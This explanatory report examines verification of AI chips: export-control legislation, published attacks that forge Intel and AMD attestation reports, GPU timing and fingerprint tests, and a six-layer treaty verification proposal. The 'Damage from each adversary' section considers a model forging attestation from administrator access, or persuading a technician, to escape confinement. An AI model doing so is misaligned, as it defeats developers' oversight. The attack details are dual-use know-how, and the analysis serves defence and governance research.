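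By early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. The Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed people who knew about the negotiations, that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed then agreed to include all three in the final version. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

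In July 2025, semiconductor industry groups asked Congress for a full technical review before it passed any law. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. CSET took a more favourable view in September 2026. It concluded that signals from the chip were the cheapest of the permitted methods, according to Infobae, which drew on MIT Technology Review, and the most effective, according to ynet.

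These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a method can be the cheapest of three and still be untested on millions of chips. The industry is right to call the method untested if it means that nobody has run such a system at full scale against determined smugglers. That is a much less convincing reason to think the basic method cannot work, given the demonstration on the H100. Nvidia's own requirement of November 2026 weakens the objection further, since the company would be unlikely to require a tool that could not report a chip's location at all. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

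Earlier drafts also addressed some of the technical concern. A version filed with the House Rules Committee in 2025 called only for technology that was feasible and appropriate when the law took effect. The House Rules Committee (2026) later published an amendment that would have the Commerce Department consult experts on firmware, hardware security and privacy, and report to Congress within 210 days.

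Deliberate evasion is the harder technical problem. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favours the bill, accepts that location checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than checks in tamper-resistant hardware. It argues that software and firmware checks would still deter large smuggling operations, because a smuggler would have to falsify the location of many thousands of chips. This argument is persuasive for smuggling on the scale of a data centre, but less so for someone who wants a few dozen chips.

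Other objections concern trust in American products. ITI, a technology trade association, says allies already doubt the privacy and security of US technology, according to Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. ITI particularly objects to a passage in the March 2026 version of the act that raises the possibility of verifying what work a chip is doing. A treaty on AI training would probably need this information, though location checks do not.

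People also disagree about how much smuggling there is to prevent. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars. In September, the research group C4ADS (2026) described several active routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. In October, Nvidia called the known diversion insignificant. The charges are not convictions, but the amounts alleged are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's description.

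Even a perfect location check would only show that a chip had already gone to the wrong country. It could not bring the chip back or disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. This would make stolen chips much less useful, but it would require the kind of off-switch that the Chip Security Act avoids.

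## Forged attestations and what they require

Every check based on attestation assumes that only the chip can use its signing key. Someone with a copy of the key can use an ordinary, unprotected computer to write a report and sign it as if the chip had produced it. The verifier's fresh nonce doesn't expose the forgery, because the forger can include it in the report. Reference values don't expose it either, because the forger can copy the right measurements from an honest machine's report. The certificates also lead back to the manufacturer, because the manufacturer certified the stolen key.

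Each Intel server chip has its own key, so stealing one does not expose the others. But Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, points out that a verifier cannot tell whether someone signed a report with a stolen key. An attacker with one stolen key can therefore make any number of unprotected machines look protected, unless the verifier notices that their reports all identify the same chip.

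*SGAxe* describes how researchers used a flaw in Intel processors to steal an attestation key from SGX and pass off fake enclaves as genuine. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with new microcode. Three later attacks, from autumn 2025, are harder to fix because they exploit the way server chips encrypt their memory.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company disclosed an attack on servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory. The attack uses an interposer, a circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and gives access to the data passing between them. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that they built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control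 of its operating system, but not a specialist laboratory.

The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An observer can't read the data directly but can recognise repeated values, which was enough for the researchers to recover secret keys.

On Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors, researchers extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys. They could then create new attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report. The machines had the status Intel calls "UpToDate", so a verifier would not have rejected them for missing security updates. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at a blockchain company that uses TEEs, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes and says that one forged report verified at the highest trust level even though it contained nonsensical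 measurements. A careful verifier would reject such measurements, but the forger could just as easily have written the expected ones.

The team also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running workloads with no TEE protection. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer, so they did not need to steal a GPU's key. A verifier trusts the software that passes on the GPU's report only because of the CPU's quote. If that quote is forged, nothing connects the report to the machine doing the work. The applications they attacked this way included a front end for a language model.

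The AMD result was narrower. On a Zen 5 server processor, the team extracted signing keys that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine. Unmitigated Risk lists AMD among the manufacturers whose attestation keys the attack extracted, but Chuang and colleagues describe stolen attestation keys only for Intel.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

Two related attacks on the older DDR4 memory had come out a few weeks earlier. WireTap, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, extracted attestation keys from Intel's SGX. Its interposer only reads memory traffic, and SecurityWeek reports that it costs less than $1,000 to build from second-hand electronics. Battering RAM, from another team, uses an interposer that interferes with memory, so an attacker can corrupt encrypted data or replace it with an older copy. The Hacker News (2025) gives that interposer's cost as $50.

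| Attack | Target | Access | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical access and control of the server's software | Intel considers it out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Physical access and control of the server's software | Both consider it out of scope, and AMD plans no fix |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the operating system | Both consider it out of scope, and AMD plans no fix |

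SEV-SNP is the current version of AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines.

A fourth attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, its interposer costs under $200, and an attacker who already controls the server's software needs only brief access to insert it. The interposer stops some new data from reaching the memory, so the processor keeps using old data as if it were current. The attack works against Intel's TDX, the server version of Intel's SGX, and AMD's SEV-SNP, because none of them checks that encrypted data is the latest version.

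### Forgery without opening the server

Other attacks need no added hardware. One exploits CVE-2024-56161, a flaw that let Google researchers load their own microcode into AMD processors. Unmitigated Risk explains that AMD's check of microcode signatures used an insecure hash. Such a hash can let unapproved microcode pass as AMD's own, and that microcode can undermine a confidential virtual machine running on the processor. An attacker needs control of the host's software, which an operator has.

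AMD fixed the flaw with an update and raised the version number that appears in attestation reports, so verifiers can reject machines without the fix. This works only if a machine with old firmware can't produce a report with the new version number. In AMD's earlier designs it could, because the attestation key stayed the same after an update. Someone could install old, flawed firmware, steal the key and sign reports for any version.

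SEV-SNP therefore derives a different key for each version. The chip holds a root secret and hashes it repeatedly:

value for version v = H(value for version v + 1)

The root secret is the value for version 255. Hashing it 244 times gives the value for version 11, and a 245th hash gives the value for version 10. Someone who breaks into version 10 can calculate the value for version 9 with one more hash, but would have to reverse the hash function to get the value for version 11. AMD applies the same principle to several linked chains, one for each layer of firmware.

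Anyone with the root secret can calculate every value. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the secret from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released. The attacker must fully control the host and be able to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. Shen and Qin replaced the firmware through the baseboard management controller, without opening the case.

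AMD and the researchers disagree about how serious this is. In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD calls the first stage a legacy attack that it dealt with in 2021 and that is impossible on modern firmware. Shen and Qin print AMD's reply about the second stage, in which an internal expert saw no need to act because the attack depends on the older flaw. But Shen and Qin found that the chip's permanent startup code still accepts the old firmware, so an operator can reinstall it.

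AMD is right about machines running modern firmware. But a remote verifier learns the firmware version from the signed report, which someone with the root secret can falsify. The safest response for a verifier that distrusts the operator is probably to stop accepting reports from Milan processors.

In *BreakFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) forged attestations on AMD's newer Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors by controlling the hypervisor, without physical access, and succeeded every time. AMD accepted that the attack was within its threat model and issued an advisory. In November 2026, The Hacker News reported another attack, Mior, which can also forge attestations but requires control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS. AMD dated one part of the fix to August but planned to give server makers the rest in December, about a month after the attack became public. Customers then have to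 wait for their server maker to release its own update.

A report can also be genuine while the machine is compromised. *Staleus* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can read and change data inside an AMD virtual machine that has passed attestation. The attacker does not need to steal a key, because the chip itself signs the report that the verifier accepts.

These examples do not show that Intel's or Arm's processors are safer. Giersfeld and colleagues leave open whether those processors have similar flaws and note that researchers have not fully studied the equivalent parts. TPMs can also be vulnerable. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists a 2026 flaw in the Trusted Computing Group's reference code for TPM 2.0 that could let a local attacker with high privileges falsify attestation keys.

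### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD say their server TEEs were never meant to withstand these physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix for the same reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which appears to be its reply to Battering RAM, also gives this reason for planning no fix.

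AMD provides firmware updates against another physical attack as an extra layer of defence, even though it calls that attack out of scope (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, 2026). An important difference may be that firmware could help in that case. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change how its current chips encrypt memory.

Chuang and colleagues accept that the manufacturers' documents exclude physical attacks, but they object that many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator. The manufacturers assume that the operator will guard the hardware, which makes sense for a cloud company protecting its reputation. But some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid attestation join, wherever the machine is, so a member can attack its own server at home.

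*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes the purpose of a TEE as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from whoever controls the data. The company running the chip still matters a great deal for physical attacks, although a customer who reads this description could easily conclude that it no longer matters.

An AI regulator that distrusts an operator is in much the same position as the blockchain networks. It needs evidence that holds even if the operator is dishonest, and the operator controls the building, has the administrators' passwords and can take as much time as it needs. Intel and AMD have been clear that their products don't promise security under these conditions, so the regulator has little reason to treat a valid quote as sufficient evidence.

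### Revocation and lists of approved processors

A manufacturer can revoke a key's certificate if it learns that the key has been stolen. The TEE.fail researchers set up an automated service that produced fake reports with a genuine Intel key, and in November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject them. However, verifiers have to download the new lists. The sample checking tool supplied with the service used a stored copy of the old ones and kept accepting the fakes. Intel also can't revoke a key that it doesn't know has leaked.

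A verifier can accept attestations only from listed processors known to be in secure places. To forge an attestation, a thief then needs a key from one of those processors. Without such a list, a key stolen from any working Intel server of the right type is enough, even if the server is an old machine bought online. Every blockchain network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail already limited who could join or began to, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

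The list has to start with chips whose keys are still secret, which may be hard to establish. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's user forum, Elod points out that someone could steal a key months or years before a machine is installed, for example from a second-hand processor. Locking the server room afterwards would not make the key secret again. Elod asks whether Intel has a procedure for replacing the key and then sealing the machine, but received no reply on the forum.

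### Proof that a server is in a guarded building

An attestation quote from Intel's TDX does not show where the server is. A blockchain engineer notes in an essay that Google publishes the firmware of its confidential virtual machines, so anyone with a suitable processor could run it in a basement and produce a quote that looks just like one from Google's data centre. Amazon and Microsoft add signatures that show a virtual machine is in their clouds. Google does this for some managed services, but when the essay appeared it did not do so for ordinary TDX machines.

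Intel has published a standard way for any data centre to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. Resetting the processor changes its identity, so the old statement no longer applies, which could help after a suspected theft. Intel had not yet released the necessary tools. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, uses human witnesses to confirm that a particular provider controls particular hardware. Having people visit every processor is slow, and the project's planned cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring were not yet in operation.

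These methods are useful for a customer who trusts a cloud provider but worries about outsiders. The provider's guards, cameras and locked doors make it difficult to attach an interposer unnoticed, even though the device is cheap. The methods are much less useful when the provider is the suspect, because it employs the guards and signs the statement. A regulator would need its own witnesses and seals, and some way to keep the provider from opening the servers between visits.

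Location estimates based on signal delay don't solve this. An attacker with a stolen key can defeat them too, and even a genuine estimate can't distinguish a guarded server room from an office across the street.

### Independent roots and better memory encryption

Chuang and colleagues found that SGX and TDX attestation both depend on a single Intel enclave that holds the certifying key. Once they had that key, they could forge either kind of report. Apple requires sensitive components to have two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker would also have to defeat a second chip.

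However, the verifier must be able to confirm that the second chip is in the same machine. TEE.fail's Nvidia experiment involved two roots of trust, Intel's for the CPU and Nvidia's for the GPU, but the attack needed to break only Intel's because it could borrow a genuine report from a GPU in another machine. In a stronger design, the CPU and GPU would each sign something that only the other chip in that machine could produce, using keys that the attacker can't extract from either.

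Connections have a similar weakness. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports research on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. According to the research, an attacker can silently redirect a connection meant for a genuine server to a compromised machine. Even two sound roots of trust are therefore of limited use if the client sends its data to the wrong machine.

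Changing the memory encryption would deal with the cause of the interposer attacks. Intel's original SGX for personal computers protected memory more strongly, but could cover at most 512 megabytes. On its servers, Intel gave up some of that protection to cover up to a terabyte. Large AI models need that capacity, so going back to the old design isn't practical.

A new design would need at least two improvements. Encryption that gives a different result each time would stop an observer from recognising repeated values, which WireTap and TEE.fail rely on. A check that data is current would stop an attacker from substituting old data, which Battering RAM and DDRop rely on. Both require storing extra data for every piece of memory, which takes up space and time. Chuang and colleagues say that combining this protection with large memories needs more research, and they expect interposers to remain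 a threat for the foreseeable future. Even if Intel and AMD solve the problem, the fix will come in new chips, and data centres will keep using the old ones for years.

### Damage from each adversary

**The model.** A model can't attach a device to a memory module, so it can't carry out the interposer attacks unless a person does that part. It might persuade or pay a technician to help, but involving a person gives the developer another chance to notice.

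The software attacks are a more realistic concern. They require control of the host, so a model inside a virtual machine would have to break out first, but a model that manages an operator's servers may already have administrator access, and sometimes access to the management controllers. There seems to be no public report of a model forging an attestation. Still, a developer should not let a model administer the machines whose attestation is meant to confine it, and should promptly install fixes for flaws such as BreakFAST.

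The attacks do the most damage when the operator carries them out, because the operator already has everything they require. The equipment costs very little compared with an AI server, and the operator can work in private.

A cluster's size offers limited protection against key extraction, although Ansari argued that a government would find it very expensive to alter thousands of chips individually. If extracting a key takes 15 minutes, taking one from each of 1,000 servers would take 250 hours, or a little over six weeks for one technician working 40 hours a week. Opening each server and fitting the device would add time, but the cost would still be small for a company that can afford the cluster. The operator may also need only a few keys, for the servers it wants to hide.

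None of these attacks extracted an attestation key from an Nvidia GPU, so an operator still needs a genuine GPU for each one it reports. A regulator can compare the GPUs' signed identities with sales records and investigate any that appear twice. This helps the regulator establish how many GPUs the operator has, but not what they are doing, because the operator can have them sign reports and then use them for something else.

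A chip's manufacturer gains little from forging attestations, because it already certifies the keys. But the attacks give new power to anyone who handles a chip after it leaves the factory, such as a reseller, repairer or previous owner. Any of them could copy the key and then sell the server in working order. A platform certificate would not reveal the copying, because the chip, its serial number and its key would all still be genuine.

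## Measurements that do not rely on the chip's own report

Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign any report, but the key doesn't make a slow computer faster. A verifier can therefore give a machine some work, time it, and compare that time with a known chip's. Power use, memory behaviour and network traffic can provide similar evidence. These measurements let the verifier infer what the machine is or does without trusting anything the chip has signed, but the verifier needs a reference, such as earlier results from a chip it trusts.

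### A task with a time limit

A timing challenge has four steps:

1. The verifier measures how long a known type of chip takes to complete a task.
2. It sends the suspect machine a version of the task that includes a fresh nonce.
3. The machine returns its answer, and the verifier checks the answer and the time.
4. If the answer is late, the verifier suspects slower hardware or a chip that was busy with other work.

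A late answer can also come from a congested network, so the verifier repeats the challenge before drawing a conclusion.

Researchers first used this idea on CPUs, to check software on machines without a security chip. In *Pioneer* (2005), Seshadri, Luk and colleagues had a computer calculate a checksum of the code doing the calculation. Altered code could still get the right checksum by reading a clean copy from elsewhere in memory, but this needed extra instructions and so took longer. The verifier had to know the exact hardware and assume that no other computer was helping. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues applied software-based attestation to Nvidia GPUs in *SAGE* (2023).

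### Four tests for a busy GPU

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* applies timing to a different question, which is whether a GPU is doing work that its operator has not admitted to. It assumes that both the server and the GPU's firmware may be dishonest. The researchers built four tests and ran them on two Nvidia chips, the small T4 and the much more powerful H100:

| Test | The GPU's task | What delays the answer | Chip |
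|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Try inputs until one has a hash below a target | Other work that needs the processors or memory | T4 |
| Repeated squaring | Square a number many times in a row | Other work on the general arithmetic units | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large random matrices until a hash of the result is below a target | Other work on the Tensor Cores | H100 |
| Memory test | Hash a large block of random data stored in the GPU's memory | Moving the data out to make room for something else | H100 |

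Solving times for the hash puzzle vary widely because the GPU may find an answer early or late. Repeated squaring takes a far more predictable amount of time. The GPU starts with a number g and calculates g^(2^T) mod N by squaring T times. Each step needs the previous result, and nobody knows a practical shortcut without the factors of N, so extra processors can't speed up a single chain.

The matrix puzzle comes closest to real AI work. The matrices have 32,768 rows and columns, so an ordinary matrix multiplication takes 32,768³, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, multiplications of individual numbers. The verifier can check the answer C = AB by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr, which takes only about 3 × 32,768², or 3.2 × 10⁹, multiplications. A wrong answer passes each check at most half the time, so it passes all five checks that the researchers used at most 1 time in 32. Rounding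 errors can make a correct answer fail, so the verifier must either allow small differences or use whole-number arithmetic.

Running a language model on the same GPU delayed the answers to all three puzzles, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The puzzles also slowed the models and used a lot of power.

The memory test runs only occasionally, at random times. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the H100's memory with random data and later requests a hash that depends on the data and a fresh nonce. Over 550 measurements, the hash took at least 350 milliseconds longer to arrive when the data was in the server's ordinary memory rather than the GPU's. Running a 72-billion-weight model pushed some of the data out of the GPU and visibly delayed the hash. The test barely slowed other work, but 60 gigabytes is most of an H100's memory, so an honest operator might need more GPUs to run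 a large model.

The researchers did not measure how often the tests raise false alarms or miss a violation, and they left the choice of time limits to later work. Their formula for the hash puzzle does allow an estimate. Suppose a GPU at the required speed takes 10 seconds per puzzle on average:

| Number of puzzles | Time limit for 5 percent false alarms | Average time if a quarter of the GPU does other work | Chance that this GPU passes anyway |
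|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 279 seconds | 267 seconds | About 60 percent |
| 200 | 2,238 seconds | 2,667 seconds | About 1 percent |

These figures leave out network delays and assume solving times follow the theory exactly. They suggest that 20 puzzles, roughly the minimum the researchers recommend, are too few to catch an operator who diverts a quarter of a GPU. The paper also describes a simpler rule, which rejects any GPU whose average time is above the target. With 20 puzzles, that rule would have about a 47 percent chance of rejecting an honest GPU that runs exactly at the required speed.

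### Help from another machine

The main weakness of a timing challenge is that another machine can answer it. An operator could forward the memory test to a spare H100 in the same building, and the trip over the local network would add only around a millisecond, compared with a 350-millisecond gap. The researchers designed their tasks to run too slowly on CPUs and other types of chip, and added a check of the GPU's rounding, but they do not try to rule out help from an identical GPU.

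A faster machine causes the same problem. If the time limit is set for an H100 and the operator secretly has a chip twice as fast, that chip can solve every puzzle on time with half its capacity and use the other half for something else.

A timed task can therefore establish a minimum for the operator's computing power but not a maximum. If a task needs W operations and the right answer arrives after t seconds, the operator's machines together performed at least W/t operations per second. They may be capable of far more, because the operator can delay its answer. A regulator could use a timed task to confirm that a cloud company has the GPUs it charges for, but not that a country has no more GPUs than a treaty allows.

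Challenging all the declared GPUs at the same moment would help, because one spare GPU can't answer for a thousand others. The operator would need roughly as much spare capacity as it wanted to hide. A regulator would still need another way to find undeclared GPUs.

### Fingerprints of individual chips

A verifier could reject a helper chip of the same model if it could tell the two chips apart. Manufacturing leaves small differences between such chips, and Tee and Happel use them to identify a GPU without relying on its key. Their program has the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter by one. Over many rounds, it records the order in which they succeed, which differs from chip to chip.

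To stop an operator from replaying an old fingerprint, Tee and Happel start each test from a number called a seed, which determines which threads race and how long each waits. A verifier would collect fingerprints for many seeds before the chip is sold and use each seed only once afterwards.

They tested 24 rented Nvidia H200s, running each one ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. Comparing one new run with the stored fingerprints identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval whose lower bound is 98.5 percent.

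This result is promising for a small group of chips, but 24 chips form only 276 pairs, while a registry of a million would have about 500 billion. Tee and Happel have not tested whether the fingerprints survive transport, ageing or changes in temperature, or shown that an operator can't simulate a chip or run the program faster. A faster run could also hide a chip's true distance from a verifier who estimates location from signal delay. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an operator who made it 1 percent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal in fibre to reach a chip 2,900 kilometres farther away and return.

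Memory delays can also identify a chip. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, measured how long each of an L40's 142 processing units takes to read from the cache they share. The time ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles, depending on the unit and the part of the cache. Two L40s had almost the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but such different patterns that a classifier separated them every time. The pattern did not change after an hour of full use. Because the test covered only two chips, the perfect score is weak evidence of how the method would work on thousands.

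Similar measurements can reveal the type of chip. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), the processing units of an H200 fell into two groups of 66, and those of a B200 into two groups of 74. In both chips, reading from the other group's side of the memory took about 30 cycles longer. An older V100 showed no such division. A customer can run this test on a rented GPU without special privileges or a manufacturer's key. Alpay and Alpay recommend it for cooperative providers but accept that an operator with physical control can refuse to run it. Unless the test uses something like Tee and Happel's changing seeds, an operator might also be able to record the pattern and replay it.

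### Screening chips by their power use

A buyer who worries about the supplier has a different problem, because a chip may have been altered before anyone recorded its fingerprint. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, tried to detect altered microcontrollers by measuring their power use. A microcontroller is a small, simple computer on one chip that might, for example, monitor a drone's battery.

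The researchers connected an Atmel XMEGA microcontroller to an inexpensive measuring board and had it encrypt short messages. They recorded the chip's power use during each encryption, collecting 2,000 of these power traces with the original firmware and 2,000 with altered firmware. They trained a neural network on only 1,600 of the original-firmware traces, so that it would flag anything unusual without having seen an attack. They used the other 400 original-firmware traces to set the alarm threshold.

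With the threshold set for 1 percent false alarms, the network flagged 93.2 percent of the altered traces. At 5 percent false alarms, it flagged 97.1 percent. The altered firmware combined four changes, which the researchers also tested separately:

| Change to the firmware | Traces flagged at 1 percent false alarms |
|---|---|
| Extra work when the message starts with a certain byte | 100 percent |
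| A delay after each encryption | 99.8 percent |
| One wrong bit in each result | 52.6 percent |
| A hidden command that returns a secret | 0 percent |

The hidden command went undetected because nobody used it during the test. Power screening can only detect a change that affects what the chip is doing at the time, so it shares a weakness with the software scans that missed dormant processor functions. Even so, it is odd that the screening flagged none of the traces, since a detector that could not tell them apart would still flag about 1 percent.

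The network may have reached the perfect score in the first row by detecting the small amount of work needed to check each message's first byte, rather than the malicious action itself. If the messages were random, only about 1 in 256 would have started with the chosen byte and triggered that action.

Thummala and colleagues describe the 93.2 percent as a share of tampered devices, but all the traces came from one microcontroller in one session. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the network could tell tampering from the ordinary differences between genuine chips. It also did not test the network on altered circuits, because all the changes were in firmware, including the one the researchers call a hardware Trojan.

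Even if the rates held for separate devices, most alarms would be false. If 10 of 100,000 microcontrollers were altered, the buyer would flag about 1,000 good chips and 9 altered ones. The method could still be useful for selecting chips for slower and more expensive examination, such as X-rays, which is how the researchers want to use it.

The researchers did not test a GPU. They warn that a network trained on one chip design or task will not work on another, and that a firmware update may require retraining. A GPU performs a huge number of operations at once and can use hundreds of watts, so normal changes in power could easily hide the effect of a small alteration. To train the network, a buyer would also need GPUs known to be unaltered, which are hard to get if the supplier is the suspect.

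### The six-layer proposal

None of these measurements is reliable enough on its own to verify a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six kinds of evidence, called layers. This RAND working paper, which had not yet been formally peer reviewed, draws on 18 expert interviews. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and countries that may try hard to hide a violation.

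A country or company would first declare its large groups of AI chips and what it uses them for. The verifier would then need to answer four questions:

- Did the declared chips do the work that the operator says they did?
- Do the resulting models, data and code obey the rules?
- Did the declared chips do any other large jobs?
- Are there any large groups of undeclared chips?

Baker and colleagues design each layer to answer all four, so that a fully working layer could verify the agreement without the others.

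| Layer | Source of evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | Neither the operator nor the supplier has defeated the chip's security |
| Network taps | Copies of some of the data that passes between chips | The verifier can read the data and knows what the declared work should send |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and similar readings, with some of the work repeated on trusted computers | The verifier can predict the readings that the declared work should produce |
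| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report a violation | Enough people know about it, and at least one is willing to speak |
| Interviews | Staff who reveal a violation under questioning | The people involved can't all lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spying on people, computers and communications | A country's agencies can find the evidence, and other countries believe them |

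In the on-chip layer, system software approved through secure boot would record which code and data produced a model, or which model and input produced an answer, and the chip would sign the record. This signed record, called a **hardware-backed workload certificate**, would connect a result to the work that produced it, which a GPU's ordinary attestation report does not do.

A certificate for one job doesn't rule out a second, secret job. Baker and colleagues therefore want the system software to make a certificate for every job and prevent the operator from deleting any. Developers have released a limited version of these certificates, but the complete system still has unsolved problems, such as how to recognise model weights that an operator has disguised. Baker and colleagues would also add tamper-proof chips that block work that breaks the rules, to deal with undeclared chips.

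This layer could provide the most precise evidence, but someone who extracts a chip's key could forge the certificates too. Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are secure enough. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

**Network taps and sensors.** The two off-chip layers use separate devices that engineers can design for security and attach to existing chips. A tap would record a random sample of the traffic between chips or servers, and the verifier would compare it with the declared work. Taps could access all the traffic between chips only if manufacturers redesigned some of the hardware that carries it. The verifier would also need either unencrypted traffic or the decryption key, which conflicts with the SL5 draft's requirement for encrypted links.

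The verifier would use analog sensors to estimate how much computing the chips did, then subtract the declared work. It would also rerun random parts of the declared work to check that the results roughly match. Both sides could guard the computers used for this. The verifier would supply and run them, while the chips' operator would control the room and limit how much information leaves it.

Small errors in the estimate matter in a very large data centre. If the verifier can estimate computing use only to within 5 percent, the operator of 100,000 GPUs could hide the work of 5,000, which is a large project by Baker and colleagues' definition.

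The three human layers need little new technology, so governments could use them soonest. Published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, and probably leave out others who would notice a violation, such as data centre staff. But a government planning a violation might involve only a small, carefully watched group, and automation could reduce the number of people needed.

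If each of the six layers has a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation and their failures are independent, the chance that all six miss it is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent. One layer can also make another harder to defeat. For example, an operator might need technicians to alter the sensors, and any of those technicians could report it.

As with Apple's two roots of trust, the calculation is too optimistic if one cause can defeat several layers. A government that can frighten its engineers into silence may also be able to order them to tamper with taps and chips. Extra layers also help little if they all have the same gap, because a violator will choose the easiest way to evade detection. For example, taps and power meters in every declared data centre would not reveal a secret one. To deal with secret data centres, the proposal relies on tracking chips from the factory onwards, on locked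 chips or servers, and on people who might disclose the site.

Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every method of evasion they considered, but they expect that determined countries could get around the technical layers until researchers have built and tested much more of the equipment. An agreement made before then would depend mostly on the human layers, whose reliability Baker and colleagues say is unclear.

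## What a match with the manufacturer's specification leaves open

A server may pass every check described so far. Its certificates lead back to the manufacturer, its measurements match the reference values, and its speed and power use are normal for its type of chip. These results are evidence that the chip does what its specification says, but much weaker evidence that it does nothing else.

Ordinary testing can establish quite well that a circuit multiplies two 32-bit numbers correctly. If the circuit gave a wrong answer for even one pair of numbers in a billion, a trillion random tests would almost certainly reveal the fault. But the same tests would probably miss an alteration that makes one particular pair also unlock protected memory. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible pairs, so a trillion random tests have only about a 1 in 18 million chance of including that one. Trying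 every pair at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuitry. It has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the harmful thing it then does. Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*, describe triggers that are even harder to set off than one rare input, such as a long sequence of ordinary inputs or a counter that starts when the chip resets. The payload may also leave every output correct. For example, a Trojan in an encryption circuit could leak the secret key through small changes in power use.

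Some tools search a design for circuits that never affect the output during tests, because a dormant Trojan would behave this way. According to Duque Antón and colleagues, other researchers have shown that an attacker can design a Trojan to evade such a tool.

Nobody has shown that the undocumented functions in the VIA and Apple chips were Trojans. In the studies below, researchers looked for alterations that they or their colleagues had made. None of the studies reports finding a Trojan in a commercial product.

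### Specifications with gaps

A specification usually describes how a chip responds to valid inputs and leaves its response to other inputs undefined, as VIA did with its test registers. A chip can therefore match its specification and still contain a Trojan that acts only in an undefined situation. A longer specification helps, but nobody can list every situation in which a complicated chip should do nothing.

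A better answer is a check that doesn't need a specification. In formal verification, software tries to prove that a design has some property for every possible input, instead of trying examples. The proof often compares the design with a golden reference, a version that everyone assumes is unaltered, but such a version may not exist. Duque Antón and colleagues compare the design with itself instead. Their method is for accelerators whose answer to each input doesn't depend on earlier inputs, such as many encryption circuits:

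1. The software makes two copies of the design.
2. It gives both copies the same inputs, but lets each copy start in any internal state, as if the two had received different inputs in the past.
3. It tries to prove that the copies behave identically from then on.
4. If the proof fails, the software returns an example of the difference, and an engineer investigates it.
5. The software also lists any parts of the design that the inputs never affect, because a Trojan controlled by a timer could be there.

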